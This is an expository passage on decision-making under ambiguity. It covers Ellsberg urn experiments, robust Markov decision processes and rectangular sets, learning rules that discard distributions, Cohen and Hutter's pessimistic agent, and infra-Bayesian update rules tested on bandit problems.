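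They also object that the "beliefs" in these theories have little to do with what economists normally mean by the word, because the theories lack a useful notion of updating. This objection is strongest against an update under which the number of black balls depends on the agent's plan. It is weaker against a credal set updated by the generalised Bayes rule, which at least describes what remains uncertain after the announcement.

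Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn, an agent can combine any two of Ellsberg's preferences, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. An agent that refuses free information keeps Ellsberg's preferences and consequentialism but gives up dynamic consistency. This explains why the refusal is not arbitrary, but critics can still say that an agent with a single distribution faces no such trade-off. The dispute then returns to whether an agent that knows nothing about the mixture of black and yellow balls has good reason to prefer known odds, and how much it should give up for them.

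Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. In everyday life, someone else can often manipulate the odds, so people learn to be wary of bets whose odds they don't know. They carry this caution into experiments where nobody is working against them. If an opponent did choose the mixture, the caution would be justified, and the right response to the announcement would depend on timing, as in Grünwald and Halpern's two games. The agent should keep to black if the opponent had to fill the urn before the draw, but bet on red if the opponent could choose the distribution after the announcement.

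### What people do in the laboratory

In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) tested which principle ambiguity-averse people give up. Their 2009 working paper gives detailed figures, which differ slightly from those in the published article. Ninety people, nearly all students, bet on balls drawn from a bucket containing 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green. They chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, once with green also paying and once without. They then made both choices again, supposing that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4.

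The researchers dropped six subjects who had reported no confidence in at least one of their choices. Of the remaining 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse.

| Principle the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 76% |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | 13% |
| Neither | 5 | 11% |

Among the subjects who were not ambiguity-neutral, 79% satisfied consequentialism and 12% satisfied dynamic consistency, compared with the 50% and 25% expected from random answers. Of the 35 subjects in the first row, 83% bet on the colour with the known count after the news, which is the choice that follows from the generalised Bayes rule with maximin. The other 17% made the choice that follows from maximum-likelihood updating.

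However, the design makes dynamic consistency hard to satisfy. Each question had its own draw. For the questions about a ball that was not green, the researchers kept drawing until they got one, so green could never pay. Subjects answering those questions were not partway through an earlier bet and had no hedge on green to preserve, so even a resolute agent could reasonably choose yellow.

Bleichrodt and colleagues had 157 subjects in Rotterdam first make Ellsberg's choices with a bag of 100 cards, 33 of them red and the rest blue or yellow. A second bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 of them red, with the same mix of colours among odd and even numbers. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, with a prize of €10. They then learned whether the card, which had already been drawn, was odd or even, and chose a colour again.

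A subject could hedge by choosing blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones, or the reverse. Either combination guaranteed 67 winning cards, compared with 66 for choosing red both times. Once the subject knew whether the card was odd or even, they could no longer hedge, and only red had known odds.

About a third of the subjects, 51, were ambiguity-averse. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. These figures probably overstate how consistent people were, because many subjects chose red every time, which satisfies both principles but gives up one winning card in the first choice. If such choices don't count as evidence of dynamic consistency, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied it, close to the 14.5% that Bleichrodt and colleagues report from the published version of the earlier experiment. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse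 subjects who hedged at first. Seventeen of them switched to red after the news, and four kept their original choice.

The experiment also bears on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation. Subjects had little reason to suspect manipulation, because they could pick their own winning colours and the people who chose the mixture of cards didn't know how it would affect anyone's winnings. A third of subjects were still ambiguity-averse, even though choosing known odds lowered their expected winnings by about 5 cents. This makes active suspicion a less likely cause, though subjects could still have been acting out of habit.

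Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe ambiguity-averse people should give up dynamic consistency. But the researchers hadn't told their subjects that news and a second choice would follow. Those who switched may have been myopic, or they might have kept to a plan or paid for a commitment if they had known about the second choice.

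## Robust planning with unknown transition probabilities

Engineers face a similar conflict when they design a machine that has to act over many steps and don't know exactly what its actions will lead to. Their usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks an action. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step earns a reward, and delaying a reward by one step multiplies its value by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

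An agent that knows the transition probabilities P can find this policy by working backwards. The value v(s) of a state s is the most the agent can expect from s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) [r(s, a, t) + γ v(t)],

where a is the action, t the next state and r the reward.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set. This is maximin applied to whole policies. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui in 2005, showed how to keep the backward calculation. The robust Bellman equation is

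v(s) = maxₐ min Σₜ p(t) [r(s, a, t) + γ v(t)],

where the minimum runs over every distribution p that the agent considers possible for that state and action. To solve it, the agent guesses the values, puts them into the right side to get new values, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the agent needs 44 rounds to reduce the error by a factor of 100.

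The equation picks a worst distribution for each state and action separately. It is therefore guaranteed to give the true worst case only if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of these separate choices.

### A contract on two tosses

Someone will toss a coin twice. The chance of heads, θ, is the same for both tosses, but the agent knows only that it is between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent owns a contract that pays 1 if the two results differ, and can sell it for 0.30 before the first toss or for 0.21 between the tosses.

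| Chance of heads | Contract at the start | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Worst case | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tosses differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at least 0.32, so a myopic maximin agent plans to keep the contract and turns down 0.30. After the first toss, the contract's worst case is 0.20 whichever way the coin landed, so the agent sells for 0.21 and is certain to end up with less than the 0.30 it refused. As in the dilation example, the later worst cases come from different distributions, here θ = 0.8 after heads and θ = 0.2 after tails.

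A sophisticated agent foresees that it would sell the contract for 0.21, so it takes the 0.30. A rectangular planner also takes the 0.30, but because the contract's worst case is 0.20 from the start. Its set of probabilities allows the chance of heads on the second toss to differ from the chance on the first and to depend on how the first toss landed.

The rectangular planner undervalues the contract even when it faces no temptation to sell later. If no offer will come between the tosses, the sophisticated agent sells only for more than 0.32, while the rectangular planner sells for 0.21. The gap is larger for a contract that pays 1 if the tosses match. This contract has at least an even chance of paying with every possible coin, but the rectangular planner again values it at 0.20.

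### Why the recursion needs a rectangular set

The same unknown number determines the transition probabilities from three states here (before the first toss, after heads and after tails), but the recursion does not account for this link. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for a closed convex set of transition probabilities, the recursion gives the correct worst case for all rewards, starting points and discount factors if and only if the set is rectangular across states. The coin example fails an equivalent condition used in the proof, which is that whatever the agent stands to gain in each next state, a single member of the set must be the worst case in every state at once.

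In another of Grand-Clément's examples, slightly simplified here, an agent abandons its plan. An unknown p lies between 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss puts the agent in room A or room B. In room A it receives an expected 1 − p. In room B it can take nothing or accept a bet with an expected value of 2p − 1. If it never bets, its worst-case expected payoff is 0. If it plans to bet half the time in room B, its expected payoff is 1/4 for every p, because the bet's expected value rises with p while room A's falls. But once the agent is in room B, the bet might have an expected value of −1, so the agent refuses it. Grand-Clément uses the example to show that a robust problem may have no policy that is best for every distribution over starting states. Such a policy always exists when the set is closed, convex and rectangular, and an agent that follows it never has reason to abandon it.

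A set of transition probabilities can be rectangular across states and still link the probabilities for different actions in the same state. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. If the planner's set reflects that exactly one door hides the prize, the planner can open a door at random and have a 1/2 chance of winning. If the set is also rectangular across actions, as in the robust Bellman equation above, it allows both doors to be empty, so the planner's worst-case chance of winning is zero whichever door it opens.

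Keeping the link between actions makes each round of the recursion harder, because the agent must find the best random mixture of actions against the worst transition probabilities. For a broad class of sets, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces this calculation to a few much simpler problems of projecting a point onto a set. This makes the less cautious kind of rectangular set more practical. The two-toss contract would still be worth only 0.20, however, because its link is between states.

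### Planning without rectangular sets

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of observations to build a region that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. They then find a policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least the chosen confidence, the policy does no worse under the true probabilities than this worst case. They also proved that finding the best policy for a general set of transition probabilities is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

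Even working out the worst case of one fixed policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues, which can be pictured as a traveller moving between n towns along one-way roads. The traveller makes no choices and earns 1 for each step spent in the home town. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and the set contains all transition probabilities that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of the roads into each town also add up to 1. This extra condition links the towns, because making one road into a town more likely leaves less probability for the other roads into it.

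Under the condition on incoming roads, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. With discounting, irregular visits are worth more than regular ones with the same average gap. The traveller's total is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this only if every return takes exactly n steps. That is possible only if some route visits every town once and comes back home. Computing the worst case would therefore settle whether the map has such a route, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is NP-hard. Without the condition, the set of possible transition probabilities would be rectangular and the recursion would find the worst case easily.

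The difficulty remains even when the set is small. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs problems in which only two versions of the transition probabilities are possible. The agent can easily evaluate a given policy by working out its value under each version, but finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent can't randomise and chooses only by the current state and time. If it can randomise, a method that improves a policy in small steps may get stuck at one that isn't the best.

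Structures weaker than rectangularity can also make planning tractable, but they need assumptions about the rewards, because Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that rectangular sets are the only tractable ones if the rewards can be anything. For example, suppose one coin with an unknown chance θ of heads decides every move, heads always leads to one state and tails to another, and the agent's reward depends only on its current state. The state with the lower value is then the worse one to enter from anywhere, so the same θ is the worst case everywhere, and the recursion works although the set isn't rectangular. The two-toss contract doesn't meet this condition on rewards because its reward depends on two successive results, with tails being good after heads and bad after tails.

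A planner can also assume a limit on the total error in its transition estimates across all states, so if the estimate for one state is far off, the others must be close to correct. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the sets of transition probabilities that such a limit allows. Each way of dividing the permitted error between the states gives a rectangular set, and the planner's full set is the union of these. This is less pessimistic than assuming the largest possible error in every state, but the planner has to consider how an adversary would divide the error.

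### Why the set may never narrow

An agent that tosses the coin many times should learn roughly what θ is. A rectangular planner learns nothing, because its set allows a different chance of heads at every toss. The original set, in which θ is the same for every toss, doesn't narrow either if the agent only conditions each distribution on the results. Each distribution has a fixed value of θ, so no result changes the probability it gives to heads on the next toss. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

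An agent can benefit from carrying out a plan that responds to evidence even when the set doesn't narrow. Suppose the prize stays behind the same door forever and the agent can keep coming back. The best policy, judged in advance, is to try a door at random and then always open the door that the first try showed to be right. In Grand-Clément's version of this problem, with γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees an expected 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that ignores the past. The benefit disappears if the set also includes the possibility that someone places the prize at random each time, since no policy can then guarantee more than 2.37.

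*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) narrows the set by discarding distributions that fit the data badly. After every observation, the agent finds the distribution that assigns the highest probability to all the data so far. It then keeps only the distributions that assign the data at least α times that probability, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the coin's range changes as follows:

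| Tosses so far | Heads | Remaining values of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.37 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

A discarded value can return if later tosses make it more plausible, because the agent repeats the test on the full record each time.

Epstein and Schneider also let the agent treat some features of the world as impossible to learn. In one example, every draw comes from a new urn of five balls. A single fair coin toss at the start decides the colour of one ball in every urn. A different person chooses the other four balls for each urn, including at least one black and one white. The agent initially gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the shared ball is black. After five draws, three of them black, this becomes a range from 0.4 to 0.8 if α is 0.1, so early evidence can widen the range. With enough draws the agent learns the colour of the shared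 ball, but it never learns how the next person will choose the other four.

Discarding distributions can also make a cautious agent too confident. *Learning under Ambiguity* (Heyen, 2014) considers two urns, each with one black ball, one white ball and a third that is black or white. A fair coin toss decided the third colour in the risky urn, but the agent knows nothing about how it was decided in the ambiguous one. Before any draw, a bet on black is worth 1/2 in the risky urn and 1/3 at worst in the ambiguous one. If the agent sees one black ball from each urn, puts it back, and applies the test with α = 0.8, the bet is then worth 5/9 in the risky urn and at least 7/12 in the ambiguous one. The agent now prefers the urn it knows less about, because it has discarded the even prior and all the more pessimistic ones.

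A smaller α prevents this switch after one draw from these urns, but Heyen proves that for every positive α, some pair of urns and some record of draws produce it. He suggests protecting certain priors from being discarded or, preferably, leaving out extreme priors from the start and never discarding any. For example, the agent's priors could put the probability that the third ball is black between 0.05 and 0.95. Each black draw doubles the odds that it is black, and each white draw halves them. Once the agent has seen ten more black balls than white, even its lowest probability is above 0.98. The drawback is that the agent has to decide in advance how extreme a prior may be.

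### Re-selecting the set at each step

An agent that chooses a new set of distributions as data arrive may change its plans for two reasons. Conditioning can change which distribution is the worst, as in the two-toss contract, and the agent can add or remove distributions. Whether the agent abandons its plans depends on whether it took both kinds of change into account when planning.

Epstein and Schneider's agent works out in advance which set it will have for the next observation after every possible history, and values its plans by working backwards through these sets. It is therefore dynamically consistent, but its values may not match those given by its original set of coins. For example, a contract that pays if the two tosses match has a true worst case of 0.50. With α = 0.5, the agent will keep only chances of heads above 0.4 after heads, and only chances of tails above 0.4 after tails,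 so it values the contract at 0.40. Without discarding, it would value the contract at 0.20. With α = 1, it will keep only θ = 0.8 after heads and θ = 0.2 after tails, so it values the contract at 0.80 from the start, although no coin in its original set gives the contract more than a 0.68 chance of paying. The agent will keep to its plan of holding the contract, but it may have paid too much for it.

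Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that has a prior over many possible models of the world and updates it by Bayes's rule. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over those models, takes one action, and repeats the process. When it chooses a policy, it doesn't plan for these later re-selections. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead.

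Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. They also prove that, with a suitable class of models and a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has never happened before. They designed the agent for dangers that nobody has observed. They object that earlier robust planners assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere, and that getting this knowledge would require visiting the failures the planner is supposed to avoid.

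The two-toss contract shows that this agent can abandon its plans. Suppose it has two equally probable models, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, and ignore discounting and the mentor. At the start, the agent keeps both models for either value of β in the table. After one toss, the better-fitting model has probability 0.8, so the agent keeps only that model if β = 0.75 but still keeps both if β = 0.95.

| Contract | Worst case at the start | After either toss, β = 0.95 | After either toss, β = 0.75 |
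|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if the tosses differ | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pays if the tosses match | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For the contract on different tosses, the agent refuses 0.30 and then sells for 0.21 under both settings. An agent that averaged the two models by Bayes's rule would still value the contract at 0.32 after the first toss and would keep it. For the contract on matching tosses, discarding a model helps the agent keep to its plan. With β = 0.95 it would sell this contract for 0.21 after one toss, but with β = 0.75 it keeps it. So re-selection doesn't always cause the inconsistency, and a more selective agent isn't always less consistent.

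The risk should decline as the agent gains experience. Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of all the models it keeps converge to the truth along the path it follows. Once the models predict nearly the same results for its policy, the worst case can't change much when the agent switches models. But this doesn't protect an agent that faces an important choice early on, or one whose models still predict different results for actions it has never tried.

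The agent could avoid abandoning plans by predicting its re-selections, as Epstein and Schneider's agent does, and accepting the lower values that may result. It could also choose a set and a policy once and then carry out the policy. Wiesemann and colleagues' guarantee works this way, but an engineer who rebuilds the confidence region after each observation and solves the problem again can run into the same conflict as Cohen and Hutter's agent. Or the agent could keep counting what its plan would have earned if the first toss had landed the other way, so that 0.32 remains the relevant figure after the toss.

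## Infra-Bayesian agents: an update rule that keeps the original plan

The owner of the two-toss contract can stick to its plan if, after the first toss, it still takes into account what the contract would have paid had the coin landed the other way. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed an update rule that keeps track of such payoffs. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, combines sets of probabilities and maximin with reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act.

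### Hypotheses about part of the world

A Bayesian learner's strongest guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a real-world agent can't meet this assumption. The world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents, so an exact description would take more computation than the agent can perform.

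An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some properties of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every other bit is 0. This hypothesis corresponds to the credal set of all distributions with this property, whatever they imply about the remaining bits. The agent can learn that the pattern holds and use it without any view about the other bits. The agent chooses by maximin, as if someone called "Murphy" were picking the worst case.

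Such an agent can abandon its plans like any other maximin agent. In an example from the same post, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, but it doesn't know which and assigns them no probabilities. In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

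| Says on heads | Says on tails | Expected reward in COPY | In REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so conditioning on it doesn't favour either. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

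It would have a reason if it remembered the other branch. Its plan to say "tails" on tails already gives it an expected 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent therefore most needs a good result on heads in REVERSE HEADS, where it gets one by saying "tails".

### A distribution with a constant attached

An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λP, c), where P is a probability distribution and λ and c are numbers that are at least zero. It assigns a payoff f the value

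λ E(f) + c,

where E is the expectation under P. The number λ is the weight of the distribution, and c records value that the agent's later choices can't change. The lower expectation of f over a set of a-measures is the smallest value that any member assigns to it. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every c is 0.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the set is scaled so that a sure payoff of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has lower expectation 1. By convention, the set also includes every pair that could be added without reducing any payoff's lower expectation, so two infradistributions are equal exactly when they give every payoff the same lower expectation.

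Suppose the agent learns that an event B is true, and that its plan would have paid g if B had been false. As before, I_B is 1 where B is true and 0 elsewhere. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update in two parts. The agent restricts each distribution to B, without rescaling it, and changes the constant from c to

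c + λ E((1 − I_B) g).

The added term is the value the agent expected from the branches it now knows to be false.

This makes the agent dynamically consistent. At the start, an a-measure values a plan that pays f if B is true and g otherwise at

λ E(I_B f) + λ E((1 − I_B) g) + c.

After the update, the first term is the value of f under the restricted distribution, and the other two add up to the new constant. Each a-measure's total is the same before and after the update, so the smallest total is also the same. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it ranked the complete plans containing them.

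The result requires an agent that always chooses by maximin and keeps the whole set, unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, which re-selects its models. The agent must also set g to the payoffs of the plan it adopted. The result covers only plans that agree wherever B is false, but once the agent knows B is true, these are the only plans it can still choose between.

The last step is renormalisation. Write V(f) for the lower expectation of f after the two changes. The renormalised value is

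(V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

Renormalisation restores the values of the two sure payoffs to 0 and 1. It can't change the agent's ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number. It fails if V(1) equals V(0), meaning the agent's worst case no longer depends on what it does. This case is the counterpart of conditioning on an event of probability zero.

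For an agent with a single distribution, V(f) − V(0) is the expectation of I_B f, and V(1) − V(0) is the probability of B. Their ratio is the ordinary conditional expectation of f given B. Because g cancels out, a Bayesian can ignore the branches that didn't happen. With a set of distributions, g generally doesn't cancel, because different payoffs can have different worst-case distributions.

### The urn again

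The urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow illustrates the rule. As before, b is the probability of black, which is at most 2/3. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, each distribution keeps its probabilities of 1/3 for red and b for black, and the probability of 2/3 − b for yellow becomes a constant.

In Ellsberg's second problem, yellow would have paid 1, so the constant is 2/3 − b.

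- A bet on black is worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 for every b.
- A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is smallest when b is 2/3. Its lower expectation is 1/3.

The agent keeps its bet on black, and the two values are the same as those it gave to "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" at the start. In the first problem, yellow would have paid nothing, so the constant is 0. Red is then worth 1/3 and black is worth 0 at worst, so the agent keeps its bet on red. It has made both of Ellsberg's choices and carried out both plans without a rectangular set or discarding any distribution.

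Adding options doesn't change this result. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent had to use different distributions once it could also take a sure 0.6, but the infra-Bayesian agent still values that option below its planned bet in both problems. The infra-Bayesian update depends on what the agent would have received on the other branches, but not on which options remain.

### What the agent has to count

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps Ellsberg's preferences and dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. Its choice between red and black depends on a payment for yellow that it can no longer receive.

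| Payment if yellow | Red before renormalising | Black before renormalising | Red after | Black after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent switches from red to black when the payment for yellow exceeds 1/2, although its evidence about the ball is the same in every row. The renormalised values aren't beliefs about the urn either. In the first row, a bet on red is worth as much as a sure 1, but the agent isn't certain of red. The values are equal because there might be no black balls, so before the announcement a payment of 1 on "not yellow" was also worth only 1/3 at worst.

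Payoffs also affect how the agent weighs its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary prior weights to several sets. After an observation, it multiplies each weight by that set's V(1) − V(0), just as a Bayesian multiplies by the probability of the observation. This multiplier reflects how much is at stake under the hypothesis as well as how well it predicted the observation. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn with 30 balls of each colour. For the second urn, the multiplier after "not yellow" is always 2/3. For Ellsberg's urn, it is 1/3 if yellow would have paid nothing and 1 if yellow would have paid 1. The weight of Ellsberg's urn therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the first case and rises to 3/5 in the second.

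The update also doesn't correct a bad plan. Suppose an agent holds the contract that pays 1 if two tosses differ, and is offered 0.21 for it between the tosses. If the agent would have kept the contract after tails, then after heads it values keeping at 0.32 and selling at 0.202, so it keeps the contract. If it would have sold after tails, then after heads it values keeping at 0.202 and selling at 0.21, so it sells. The same holds with heads and tails exchanged. Always selling is therefore as stable as always keeping, although it is worth 0.11 less, so the agent has to find the best complete plan at the start and remember it.

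Proponents of infra-Bayesianism acknowledge that an equivalent update rule already existed. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1991, published 1993) gave axioms for several ways of updating without a unique prior, using the agent's ranking of actions and no a-measures. The agent compares two actions after an event by fixing what it would have received if the event hadn't happened, then checking which of the two complete actions it preferred at the start. Infra-Bayesianism mainly adds a link between such a rule and reinforcement learning.

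The geometric rule and Dempster's rule are the cases where that fixed payment takes an extreme value. Their answers for the urn are in the first and last rows of the table, respectively. Both rules led to a sure loss in the prison, where each agent priced every ticket by the same rule, regardless of what else it held. The infra-Bayesian agent instead uses the payments its own plan would have produced. If it foresaw the offers and chose the best plan, that plan was worth at least as much as making no trades, so carrying it out can't lead to a sure loss.

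### Learning when the sets are unknown

An agent may also not know which credal set is correct. Learning theorists measure its success by regret, the gap between a benchmark reward and the reward it receives.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, and the agent doesn't know these sets. On every round, an adversary may choose any distribution from the chosen arm's set, based on the whole history. Regret is measured against the expected reward the agent could have guaranteed had it known the sets. For certain classes of hypotheses with a linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose total regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound on average regret is a tenth as large after 10,000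 rounds as after 100.

One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed expected number of trips, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and the division may depend on the lights. The algorithm learns the expected number of trips and treats the division as chosen by an adversary. It approaches the shortest waiting time that the city could guarantee against the worst division. Methods that assume a fixed distribution for each setting don't apply, and neither do standard adversarial methods, which need the reward to vary regularly with the setting.

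Kosoy acknowledges that this approach uses a weaker benchmark. Suppose one arm always pays 0.4, while another can pay anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and in fact pays 0.8 every time. An agent that always picks the first arm has no regret by this benchmark, although it earns half of what it could have.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the second arm gives a reward of 0.8, which is true as well. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis must get an average reward of nearly 0.8. Its guarantee is as good as the one given by the most favourable true hypothesis in its class.

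They keep the maximin benchmark partly because the usual alternative, the best action in hindsight, can be impossible to approach in reasonable time. For some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

Their framework covers such processes by treating a policy for a whole episode as one action. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they bound regret by H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound was H²∛(SAT²). Multiplying the number of episodes by 1,000 multiplies the new bound by about 32 and the earlier one by 100. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can also achieve regret that grows with √T.

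These results show that an agent can learn with imprecise hypotheses, but they don't test the update rule. The hypotheses are ordinary credal sets without constants. The agent chooses its policy for an episode before the episode begins, so it has no opportunity to reconsider the plan halfway through.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. It stores only the a-measures at the corners of its set, because these are enough to find a worst case. The update creates no new corners, so the agent can update each stored a-measure separately. When they gave the agent a single a-measure as a check, it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

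In another test, the chance of a reward could change every round but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain the chances were at one corner of the permitted range. But as the paper notes, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm.

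The most informative test is the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse of the two possibilities. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

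| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a badly wrong prior, but it does no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the poorer arm in these worlds adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose that arm 99 times.

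The comparison also depends on how extreme the wrong prior is. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, or an expected loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian that has worked out which arm gives a reward more often will avoid the trapped arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above 4%, so one that started at 50% would have been cautious too. The experiment shows that not needing a prior helps when the available one is very wrong, but not that caution requires a-measures.

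Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing 1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy in that range. They gave the agent the full set-up in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

All of these problems are stateless, meaning an action never changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The experiments therefore don't test whether the update keeps an agent to a plan with several steps. Aryal and colleagues leave such problems, along with large sets of hypotheses, to future work. They also note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in the theoretical bounds.

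### Objections to planning for the worst

A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's post described an agent playing a bandit game while a meteor might kill it at any moment. Ideally, the agent would ignore the meteor and play well. The reply was that it will, if it gives 95% weight to the ordinary game and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen. Under the second hypothesis, the agent might die whatever it does, so every action has the same worst case and the hypothesis doesn't affect its choice.

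The commenter answered that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal, since the agent could still enjoy itself or say tearful goodbyes, and a maximin agent might spend its time on that. The defender conceded this for an agent that doesn't assign the meteor a probability, but not for one that gives it a small weight. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 0.1 more than playing if the meteor comes and 0.01 less if it doesn't. With weights of 5% and 95%, saying goodbye has an expected gain of 0.005 and an expected loss of 0.0095, so the agent plays. If the agent has no weights and the meteor is the worst case, it says goodbye.

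This reply makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on which uncertainties receive weights. In the trap bandit, the designers didn't assign weights to the safe and risky worlds, and the agent did worse in safe worlds as a result. If they had assigned weights, they would have had to choose the right ones, as a Bayesian must. The theory allows both weighted and unweighted uncertainty but doesn't determine which uncertainties should receive weights.

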